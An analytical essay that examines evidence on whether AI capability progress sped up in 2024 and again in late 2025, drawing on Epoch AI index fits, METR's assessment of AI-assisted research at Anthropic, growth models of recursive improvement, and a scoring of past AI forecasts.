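For the December analysis, Epoch AI took 149 models released over four years and kept the 17 scores that set a record. It fitted a line with one bend to those scores, trying 5,000 dates for the bend. The date that gave the smallest squared errors was 8 April 2024. The line rose 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it.

The bent line scored 3.4 points better than a single straight line on the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which is moderate evidence for a change. However, the calculation counted the date of the bend as one ordinary parameter, which understates the effect of searching thousands of dates. Adding a penalty for one more parameter would have cut the advantage to about 0.6, which barely favors the bent line.

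When Epoch AI resampled the record scores 2,000 times, the bent line had the better BIC in about 80% of the samples. This share is not the probability that the trend changed, because any accidental bend in the original scores also appears in the samples. Resampling is more useful for showing how uncertain the estimates are. The 90% interval was 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date.

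### When did the faster trend begin?

Estimates of the speed-up's date vary even when they use the same data. An independent analyst fitted a bent line to the logarithm of METR's time horizons, then refitted it thousands of times, leaving out a random 20% of the models each time. The median date for the bend was about six months earlier than the one Epoch AI found for METR's measure.

| Data and method | Estimated date | Range |
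|---|---|---|
| ECI, bent line | 8 April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 (90% interval) |
| METR time horizons, bent line | October 2024 | – |
| METR time horizons, bent line, 20% of models left out | Late April 2024 (median) | January 2023 to May 2024 (5th to 95th percentile) |

The first reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out on 12 September 2024, after both ranges end. They could still have caused the speed-up, because fitting a bent line can give too early a date if progress jumped. The two halves of the line have to meet, so the fit can only account for a sudden jump by starting the steeper half sooner.

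A September 2026 analysis by Epoch AI has separate trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. On the day o1-preview came out, the lines stood at 137.3 and 132.6 respectively. Extended backwards, they cross in early February 2024. So even if reasoning models had caused the whole change, a bent line could have dated it seven months too early.

Even so, part of the speed-up seems to have come before reasoning models. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023 and held the top score for almost a year, itself a record according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Claude 3 Opus narrowly beat it with 126.5 in February 2024. Over the next 12 months, the best non-reasoning score rose 11 points to GPT-4.5's 137.6. The average of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models therefore combines an almost flat year with one nearly as fast as the reasoning trend.

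That average also depends heavily on GPT-4. Without it, the line through the other nine non-reasoning records rises 10.8 points a year instead of 6.4. GPT-4's score is uncertain, with a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1, and the version released three months later scored only 121.9. But GPT-4's score is not the only evidence for the slow period. In the longer series from December 2025, the record rose only about 4 points a year between GPT-3.5 in March 2022 and Claude 3 Opus, although scores from before 2023 are especially uncertain.

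METR's data are consistent with this. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, had a time horizon of about 30 minutes, compared with 22 minutes for o1-preview. Progress therefore probably sped up in 2024, but it is less clear that it did so all at once in September.

### The eight curves

The April 2026 study by Epoch AI used four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index combining several mathematics benchmarks, and results from WeirdML V2. In WeirdML V2, models write machine-learning code with only five attempts and no outside tools.

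In the formulas below, y is the metric, t is the number of years since the first observation, and the other letters are constants estimated from the data.

| Curve | Formula | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models and another for the rest | Constant within each group |
| Bent line | One line, or two that meet | Changes at most once |
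| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c·ln t) | Rises, but by less and less each year |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Keeps rising |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct) | Rises by a fixed percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

The reasoning split lets progress jump when reasoning models appear and then continue at a new steady rate. The bent line allows a new rate but no jump, and it includes the bend only if that improves the BIC. The last five curves are superlinear, meaning the rate can keep rising smoothly.

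Epoch AI tested the curves by hindcasting with an expanding window. It fitted each curve to the results up to a cutoff date and measured the errors on later ones. It then added the next result, refitted the curve and repeated the test until the data ran out. The first cutoff was June 2024 for the ECI, January 2024 for METR's time horizons, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML, so that every curve started with at least four or five points. The main score was the root-mean-square error over the six months after each cutoff.

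Choices in preparing the data could have affected the result, so Epoch AI prepared each metric in four ways:

- only the models that set a record on release;
- the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record;
- the best score available on each day, which stays flat between records;
- a daily series that rises in a straight line from one record to the next.

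More frequent releases can look like faster progress in the other versions, a problem the last version addresses. Epoch AI also calculated errors for the two release-based versions in two ways, weighting either each release or each day equally.

Finally, Epoch AI checked whether the winning curve depended on a few observations. It removed each release in turn, or each continuous tenth of a daily series, and recalculated the errors. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials joined the set of best performers. This is a low threshold, because in a series of 20 or fewer releases, a curve has to beat the winner in only one trial.

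### Which curve predicted best?

Separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted later results best on the ECI, METR's time horizons and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. A single straight line predicted best on WeirdML. Epoch AI found that its main conclusions held for all four ways of preparing the data.

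The results fit a jump and a faster steady rate better than a rate that keeps rising. If progress among reasoning models had kept accelerating, a single straight line for all of them should have fallen increasingly below the actual results, and the superlinear curves should have predicted better. A smooth curve fitted to data with a one-off jump also tends to forecast too much progress, because the curve turns the jump into continuing acceleration.

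But several superlinear curves did nearly as well on each of the three metrics, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. The series are short, and the curves have little time to diverge in six months. The most accurate six-month forecast is therefore only weak support for preferring the same curve over five years.

The reasoning split also benefited from hindsight, because Epoch AI chose it already knowing that reasoning models had been important. No reasoning models were available at the first ECI cutoff, in June 2024. A forecaster needs at least two points to draw a line, and the second reasoning model to set an ECI record, o1, came out in December 2024. The bent line better shows what a forecaster could have done at the time, since its break is estimated from the scores alone, but it did not predict as well as the split.

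The division between the two groups is also partly a convention. In its September 2026 analysis, Epoch AI counted every model released after GPT-4.5 (February 2025) as a reasoning model, so from then on the split is by release date.

None of the five superlinear curves could bend downwards, and the full set of eight included no S-curve or damped trend. The study therefore compares steady progress with acceleration but does not test most forecasts of a slowdown, such as the S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to time horizons.

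The three metrics that sped up also lean towards mathematics and programming. AI companies have concentrated on these fields, where a computer can often check the answer. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. WeirdML's results do not clearly support this, because it also involves programming. Its results may differ from the other three because it strictly limits attempts and tools, and companies have not trained models for such conditions. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a modest speed-up.

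High ECI scores do not guarantee equally good results at work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. This is evidence of how good the models are, and they could still be improving quickly at tasks where they fall short.

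### Has the faster trend continued?

Results published after December 2025 allow a test without hindsight. GPT-5.2 Pro set the record that month with a score of 155.1. If the record had then risen by 15.5 points a year, the faster rate that Epoch AI had just estimated, it would have reached 162.7 on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5, which came out that day, scored 162.5. The older rate of 8.3 points a year would have given 159.2. A forecaster who accepted the trend break and assumed no further acceleration would have been off by 0.2 points after those six months.

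In September 2026, Epoch AI fitted a line to 13 record scores and described the rise since the first reasoning models as linear, at 14 points a year. A quadratic fitted to the same scores bends upwards, with the rate rising by about 2.6 points a year each year, but the standard error of that increase is about 2.5. Because the bend is so uncertain, there is little reason to expect the quadratic to forecast better than the line.

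For a few months in 2026, the frontier looked more likely to be slowing. It gained only 0.8 points between late April and mid-August, while the trend implied a gain of more than 4. The next table compares the best score at several dates with the line from September.

| Date in 2026 | Best score so far | Trend line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April (GPT-5.5 Pro) | 161.7 | 160.1 | +1.6 |
| 9 June (Claude Fable 5) | 162.5 | 162.0 | +0.5 |
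| 13 August (no new record) | 162.5 | 164.5 | −2.0 |
| 9 November (Claude Fable 5.2) | 174 | 167.9 | +6.1 |

The gap in August was not unusual. GPT-5 Pro had been slightly further below the line in October 2025, and the record was back on the line by December.

The November score is harder to dismiss. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, beating the previous high of 169 from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The score was about five months ahead of the trend of 14 points a year, and just above the 90% prediction interval's upper limit of 173.9 for that date. Adding this one model to the quadratic fit raises the estimated bend from about 1 standard error to 3.5.

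Part of the gap may come from changes in the index. Lee had put GPT-6 Astra at 166, three points below its November score, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Epoch AI had since changed its statistical method, which moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about 1 point on average. Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the new scores also depend on how the method handles perfect benchmark results. In the ECI formula, an expected score of exactly 100% would require infinite capability, so the method has to cap it somewhere below 100%.

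If Claude Fable 5.2's score were 3 points lower, the bend would still be about 2.4 standard errors. That would normally count as statistically significant, but the calculation assumes independent errors and relies on one new score at the end of the series. GPT-6 Astra also scored above the line, which makes a fluke somewhat less likely. Bogaart and colleagues still call the new record "just one data point". A few more releases should show whether the frontier stays above the old line.

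### What could have caused the 2024 speed-up?

The most common explanation for the speed-up is reinforcement learning. A model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the methods that worked more likely. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, described this as the new major stage of training in 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025). Models learned by themselves to break problems into intermediate steps. Reinforcement learning would explain why the speed-up is so clear in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. The speed-up could also have begun before o1-preview, since companies can use reinforcement learning on models that do not reason at length.

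Using more computing power to reason about each question improves results separately from reinforcement learning, though the two methods arrived together. On the AIME, a US school mathematics contest used as a benchmark, about 100 times as much computing power per question typically raises a model's score from 20% to 80%. A tenfold increase in the computing power used for reinforcement learning has brought only about half the gain of a tenfold increase per question, so the same improvement would take roughly 10,000 times as much.

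Companies could afford large increases in reinforcement learning at first because they started from a low level. Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning for OpenAI's o3 used about 10% as much computing as pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. For xAI's Grok 4, it estimates between 10% and 100%. Going from 10% to 100% is a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, but it multiplies the total computing for training by only 1.8. The next tenfold increase would multiply the total by 5.5.

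If this cheap expansion caused most of the speed-up, progress should slow once it ends, unless budgets grow or methods improve fast enough to make up for it. The ECI shows no slowdown yet, more than two years after o1-preview. That is some evidence against a brief boost, but budgets have also kept growing. Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It grew about sixfold in 2023, so a faster expansion of computing in 2024 cannot explain the speed-up, although chips installed in 2023 may have helped to train models released later.

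Larger spending on reinforcement learning did not always bring the sudden jump some people had thought possible. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a time horizon of 8 hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, reached about 2.3 hours. The doubling time of METR's time horizon had fallen from a historical average of about 210 days to 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025, so progress in 2025 was roughly 50% faster than the historical average.

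A lull after GPT-4, when companies released few models with much larger pre-training runs, may explain some of the contrast with earlier years. A slow decade similarly exaggerated the 1985 speed-up in Nordhaus's computing record. AI-assisted research is a less likely cause of the 2024 change, since the coding agents of the time were too weak to contribute much.

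## Did AI progress speed up again in late 2025?

The industry's best ECI scores began rising faster in 2024, but progress in Anthropic's models seems to have sped up later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company has improved its models about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI now accounts for most of the speedup. The rate of improvement could keep rising if AI is speeding up the research that produces better AI, but it may hold steady or fall back if the cause was a training method or a larger model.

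### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

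The main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes benchmarks that outsiders cannot see. METR compared the rise in the AECI since October 2025 with the rise from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Estimate | New rate as a multiple of the old |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5–2.8 |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1–2.9 |
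| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times its old rate, making almost two years of its earlier progress in one year. The confidence interval excludes a steady trend, but only for one way of analysing the data. At least one reasonable alternative shows almost no acceleration. METR's overall conclusion is that progress was "around twice" as fast, but this covers only well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

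METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, in which case part of the later rise is an artefact. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, but says this estimate is substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025, but is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR says much of that evidence "had multiple plausible interpretations", and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Outsiders can examine the AECI trend, but most of the key evidence is redacted, so they have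 to take the 80% estimate largely on trust.

The estimate also matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold at a doubling of progress that AI could plausibly have caused. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

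### The first estimates, in April

Anthropic had already reported an upward bend in its AECI trend in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. The size of the bend depended on which model started the faster trend. The rate rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if that was Claude Opus 4.5, but from 15.7 to 67.4 if it was Opus 4.6, released less than three months later.

Later models allow a rough test of the two estimates. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's graph on the forum LessWrong, reports that the trend METR fitted to data up to October rises by about 29 points a year. The smaller April estimate held up well for six months, but the larger one, which was based on the fewest models, was more than double the later trend. This supports a new steady rate, at least over that period.

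In April, Anthropic attributed the bend to advances by human researchers, not to help from AI. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the company's analysis, lists several weaknesses in the index. Few benchmarks were hard enough for Mythos Preview, and choosing a different reasonable set could raise or lower its score. The slope also reflects the work that went into building a model, not what that model will contribute to the next one.

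### How the rate could keep rising

AI can help researchers write code, run experiments and choose what to try next. Each improvement could then bring the next one sooner. But improvements tend to get harder to find, so whether progress speeds up depends on which effect is stronger.

Let A be the efficiency of AI methods and R the research effort that goes into improving them. A simple model is

dA/dt = c·R·A^(1−β),

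where c is a constant and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If R stays constant and β is positive, the growth rate of A falls over time. Suppose instead that better AI raises research effort in proportion to A^m. Then

dA/dt = c·A^(1+m−β).

In Ord's analysis, growth is hyperbolic if m is larger than β, exponential if they are equal, and gradually slows if m is smaller. Each doubling of A multiplies the next doubling time by 2^(β−m). Each doubling therefore takes 13% less time than the last if m is 0.2 above β, and 15% more if m is 0.2 below it.

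Research also needs computing power for experiments, and better AI does not immediately supply more chips. If labour and compute matter equally, so that R is the square root of their product, doubling researchers' output with compute fixed raises R by only 41%. This lowers m, which weakens the feedback.

Growth in compute can sustain a steady trend in AI progress without any feedback, despite diminishing returns. Kwa (2026), in a research note for METR, puts that growth at threefold a year. If compute's share of research is about 0.45, this alone multiplies research effort by about 1.6 each year. The trend would slow if compute grew more slowly.

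*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

### Cotra's calculation

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, its effect on researchers must be much larger than a doubling. Cotra (2026) works through the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra did not work on METR's assessment or see the unredacted version.

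The calculation treats AI capability as training compute multiplied by software efficiency, so their growth rates add. If software supplied half of earlier progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software must improve three times as fast for the total growth rate to double. If software supplied two-thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up.

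Software progress in turn depends on both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, the gain in researchers' output must be the square of the gain in software progress, or 4 to 9 times. Diminishing returns raise the figure further, because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate for today is 10 times, close to the 12 times that Anthropic staff informally report.

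In Cotra's comparison, a tenfold gain means that each researcher gets ten days of work done in a day, including the reading, thinking and conversation, which is different from having ten assistants. As models improve, this gain would grow and bring the next models even sooner. If the effect compounds, Cotra's "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year.

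The next table applies the first two steps of the calculation to different assumptions, before any adjustment for diminishing returns. The 1.72 and 1.32 are METR's figures of 1.9 and 1.4 with only 80% of the increase credited to AI.

| Overall pace due to AI | Software's share of earlier progress | Labour's share of research | Gain in researchers' output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 times | 1/2 | 0.5 | 9 times |
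| 2.0 times | 2/3 | 0.5 | 6.3 times |
| 2.0 times | 1/2 | 0.3 | 39 times |
| 1.72 times | 1/2 | 0.5 | 6.0 times |
| 1.32 times | 1/2 | 0.5 | 2.7 times |

Diminishing returns affect Cotra's argument in two opposite ways. The more quickly improvements become harder to find, the more AI must already be helping researchers to sustain the present pace. But rapidly diminishing returns also mean a high β, which makes it less likely that the rate will keep rising. Even a tenfold gain today would not by itself show that m is larger than β.

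Other estimates of the gain are lower. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helped with nothing else. With equal weights on code and other work, eight times the code means √8, or about 2.8, times the output.

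That result barely depends on how easily code and other work can substitute for each other, but it depends more on the quality of the code. In an early-2025 METR trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Adjusting for this lowers the estimated gain to about 2, and Kwa settled on about 2.5.

Kwa also used a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which a labour gain of U times multiplies the pace of overall progress by U^0.55. A gain of 2.5 times makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, close to the part of METR's main estimate that AI would explain. Doubling the pace takes a gain of 3.5 times under this formula, whereas Anthropic's analysis in April implied a gain of about 40 times. These estimates differ too much for either the pace or the labour gain to be inferred reliably from the other.

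Reports from staff do little to narrow the range. One reading of an informal survey in April implied that Mythos Preview had helped Anthropic staff as much as making them four times faster at everything would have. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt found this very unlikely. According to Todd, Greenblatt put the true increase in labour productivity at a factor of about 1.6. An earlier METR study also found that developers thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

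### Did each company speed up only once?

The most important rival explanation comes from *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong page of short posts by a pseudonymous writer. After METR published its assessment, nostalgebraist split the industry's ECI scores by company. The 2024 speed-up appeared in OpenAI's models but not in Anthropic's. Anthropic's speed-up came in late 2025, and it is visible in public ECI scores without the AECI or any internal models.

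Each company's pace of progress therefore roughly doubled once and was fairly steady before and after. If the industry's pace had already doubled and AI assistance had then doubled it again, the frontier would now be moving about four times as fast as before 2024, but it is not. The late-2025 change may simply be due to Anthropic adopting large-scale reinforcement learning, the usual explanation for the 2024 speed-up, later than other companies.

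A company can double its rate of progress without the industry's rate doubling, because the industry record tracks only the leading company. Suppose the leader gains 16 points a year and is 5 points ahead of a rival that speeds up from 10 points a year to 20. The rival takes 15 months to catch up, and until then the industry record rises at the same rate as before. After that, the record rises 25% faster, although the rival's own rate doubled.

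Industry totals can produce the opposite error, because a total can accelerate even if every company in it grows at a constant rate. Todd found that combined revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Much of the speedup came from Anthropic's rising share of the total, since Anthropic was growing about 10-fold a year and OpenAI 3- to 4-fold.

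METR and nostalgebraist both think that factors other than AI influenced the start of Anthropic's speed-up. Unlike nostalgebraist, METR mainly credits AI with keeping the rate high since then. Its reasons are redacted. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the redacted case is stronger than the public one, but outsiders cannot check this.

If reinforcement learning arrived late, that would also explain why Anthropic caught up with OpenAI, though steady growth in spending may have contributed. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts growth in compute spending at 4-fold a year for Anthropic and 3-fold for OpenAI. Constant 4-fold growth could make Anthropic's trend steeper than OpenAI's without any acceleration.

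If reinforcement learning caused the faster progress, the fast period should end. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* predicted a return to slower progress in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable fraction of compute. *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* estimated that its total effect would be to move the long-run trend in time horizons forward by less than a year. dprkay thinks reinforcement learning's share of training compute may already be too high to double again. If so, each further month of fast progress makes reinforcement learning a less likely explanation.

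### A jump from a larger model

Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to use as Anthropic's previous best model, which suggests it is about five times larger. This increase in size could have caused a one-time jump in the AECI, after which progress continued at the old rate.

Mowshowitz thinks this explanation fits the public models alone but not the unreleased models in METR's data, because their scores kept rising quickly after Mythos Preview. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

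A jump could still explain part of the rise. When dprkay allowed for a jump at Mythos Preview, the later trend was 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one. Starting the faster trend ten weeks later, to give researchers time to use the new model, raised the ratio to 1.69. These are informal fits to a few points, but they show that a jump and a faster rate can both be present. They also reduce how much of the speed-up AI assistance has to explain.

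METR says that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This does not fully exclude a jump, because METR may mean only that compute did not produce the steeper slope. Hiring may also have contributed. Two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mentioned it, and one of them called it the biggest factor.

### What evidence would separate the explanations?

Anthropic's next few AECI scores will be the most direct test. The table below projects future scores in four ways, starting from Claude Fable 5.2's score of 179.4 in November 2026. The old rate is 15 points a year and the new one is 29.

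| Rate after November 2026 | May 2027 | November 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to the old rate | 187 | 194 |
| Stays at the new rate | 194 | 208 |
| Rises by 25% a year | 195 | 212 |
| Doubles every year | 197 | 221 |

For the public ECI, the 90% prediction interval around Epoch AI's September trend line extended about 6 points above the line by November. If the AECI is about as noisy, a return to the old rate should be distinguishable from the new steady rate by around April 2027, and a rate that doubles every year should be distinguishable by about August 2027. If the rate rises by only 25% a year, the gap between that path and the steady one will not reach 6 points until early 2028.

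*Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026) cites a new score from a company post of 4 December, an AECI of 186.3 for an internal Anthropic model. A reply called this on trend because it roughly continues the pace between two recent Opus models. But most of the record consists of released models, and companies have a model for some time before they release it. A public model should reach 186.3 in early February 2027 if progress is 29 points a year, or in late April if it is 15. The model's release date will therefore help show which rate is right, unless Anthropic delays the model for safety reasons or never releases it.

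*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports a second measure of progress, Anthropic's pretraining loss over time, which shows how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. If reinforcement learning caused the whole speed-up, this loss should have stayed on its old trend while the AECI rose faster. A larger model would produce a one-time drop in the loss. If AI is speeding up research in general, the loss should keep falling faster than training compute alone can explain. One reader inferred from Anthropic's graph that Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 shared the same pretraining. If so, the improvement between them came from later stages of training.

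OpenAI's models offer another test. Under nostalgebraist's explanation, OpenAI has already had its speed-up and should stay on its newer trend. If AI assistance is the main cause of Anthropic's speed-up, OpenAI should speed up again, since its models are nearly as capable. GPT-6 Astra scored above the industry trend in November, but a single model is only weak evidence of a second speed-up.

Grendel1209 (2026) argues in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that OpenAI's internal data are evidence against a speedup. Researchers there were using about ten times as much AI in November as in July, and code per contributor had also grown steeply, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. A shortage of compute would produce this pattern. Researchers could still make more progress with the same number of experiments by choosing them better, so the data weaken METR's conclusion but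 don't refute it.

Benchmarks may also overstate progress on the work that the feedback depends on. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with data on real research tasks at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. From June to October, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than the extrapolations implied. The AECI could therefore keep rising quickly while the benefit to researchers grows more slowly, which would keep m low and make continued acceleration less likely.

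## Have AI forecasts that assumed acceleration done better?

People have published dated forecasts of AI progress since at least 2018, so some can now be scored. Few came with an explicit competing forecast, but they can usually be compared with a steady trend extended from the date they were made.

### Training compute after 2018

Growth in training compute, the number of calculations it takes to train a model, sped up in the early 2010s. In May 2018, OpenAI's *AI and compute* reported that compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet, a 2012 image recogniser, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind published in October 2017. An addendum in OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* put the doubling time from 1959 to 2012 at about two years, roughly the pace of Moore's law.

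OpenAI thought the new rate could last several more years if companies had enough reason to pay for it, but it did not assume that the doubling time would keep shrinking. The table extends both rates from AlphaGo Zero to March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, some 67 times as many as GPT-3.

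| Doubling time from October 2017 | Growth by May 2020 | Growth by March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | 560-fold | 570,000-fold |
| 2 years | 2.4-fold | 6.5-fold |
| Outcome | 1.5-fold (GPT-3) | about 100-fold (GPT-4) |

By 2023, the fast trend was nearly 6,000 times too high, while the old trend was much closer, at about 15 times too low. Someone who concluded from GPT-3 in 2020 that growth had stalled would also have been badly wrong, since compute then grew 67-fold in under three years.

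OpenAI's own figures gave reason for doubt. OpenAI estimated that the hardware for the largest runs cost single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. It concluded that absolute limits were far away. But at one doubling every 3.4 months, the cost of a run would grow from $5 million to $1 trillion in about five years. If chip prices halved every two years, that would add less than a year. Two months after OpenAI's post, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, called the growth "astoundingly fast" and examined how long it could last.

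The slower rate came from *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), which covered 123 systems, whereas OpenAI had used 15. It also found that growth had sped up around 2010, but it put the doubling time since then at 5.7 months for ordinary systems. Around late 2015, companies began to train a few models, starting with AlphaGo, that used roughly 100 times as much compute as the rest. Among these, the doubling time was 9.9 months, with a 95% interval from 7.7 to 17.1.

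On this account, OpenAI had fitted a single trend line to the ordinary systems and the later large ones, which made a one-off jump look like faster growth. Sevilla and colleagues were not confident that the two groups were distinct, and they had only 16 large models. Still, a 9.9-month doubling time from AlphaGo Zero onwards gives 95-fold growth by March 2023, which almost exactly matches the actual growth. Their dataset ran to early 2022, so most of that match is a fit to past data.

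### Steinhardt's contest

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid for forecasts of scores on four AI benchmarks. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best score on each benchmark as of 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The two best-known were MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in many subjects.

| Benchmark, June 2022 | Forecast | Result |
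|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Image recognition under adversarial attack | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. Hypermind's interface limited how wide an interval people could enter, but that does not explain the miss on MATH. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, used different software and still gave only about a one-in-four chance of a MATH score above 50% by 2026.

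The Hypermind forecasters expected progress on MATH to accelerate, with yearly gains growing from 6 percentage points to 21. From a starting score of 6.9%, they forecast scores of 12.7%, 21%, 31% and 52% in successive years. But percentages are a poor scale for measuring acceleration, because scores tend to rise slowly near 0% and 100%. Under the ECI formula, the log-odds of a score P, ln(P/(1 − P)), rise in a straight line if a model's capability grows steadily.

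| MATH score | Forecast | Log-odds | Result | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | – | – | 6.9% | −2.6 |
| June 2022 | 12.7% | −1.9 | 50.3% | 0.0 |
| June 2023 | 21% | −1.3 | 69.6% | 0.8 |
| June 2024 | 31% | −0.8 | – | – |
| June 2025 | 52% | 0.1 | – | – |

On this scale, the forecasters predicted a nearly steady trend, with gains of 0.5 to 0.9 a year. MATH scores actually rose by 2.6 in the first year and then by 0.8 in the second, which was about the rate the forecasters had expected.

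The jump came from Minerva, a Google model that had extra training on mathematical text, reasoned step by step and chose the most common of many answers. Nobody could have extrapolated this jump from past scores, because the benchmark was new, few models had attempted it, and its creators had found that accuracy rose very slowly as models got larger. A forecaster who extended that pattern would have done even worse than the Hypermind crowd. It would have been better to assign a higher probability to a sudden jump, since scores on a new benchmark often rise sharply once researchers start working on it.

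The misses on MMLU had more to do with information that forecasters could have used. The median Hypermind forecast for June 2023 was 72.5%, but Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, had already pointed out that combining two published methods should give 74.2%. GPT-4 then scored 86.4%, mostly because it was a larger model trained on more data, which was a familiar cause of improvement.

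Steinhardt's own forecasts from July 2022 did better. The 2023 results fell at the 41st percentile of the MATH forecast and the 66th percentile of the MMLU forecast. Steinhardt had listed possible improvements, such as larger models and better step-by-step reasoning, and estimated how much each might add. This method worked without assuming anything about whether overall progress was accelerating, although two questions are a very small test of it.

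### Later tournaments and surveys

Forecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were surprised in the same way. The tournament asked AI experts and superforecasters (generalists with strong records) about several kinds of risk. In the first round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%, and the best score passed that a year early. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts.

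Forecasters do not always expect too little progress. Open Philanthropy (2023), an analysis of AI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, cites a July 2021 study of 64 resolved questions that found weak, inconclusive signs that forecasters expected too much. Steinhardt also ranked the Metaculus crowd as high as or higher than every other group on MATH and MMLU in 2023.
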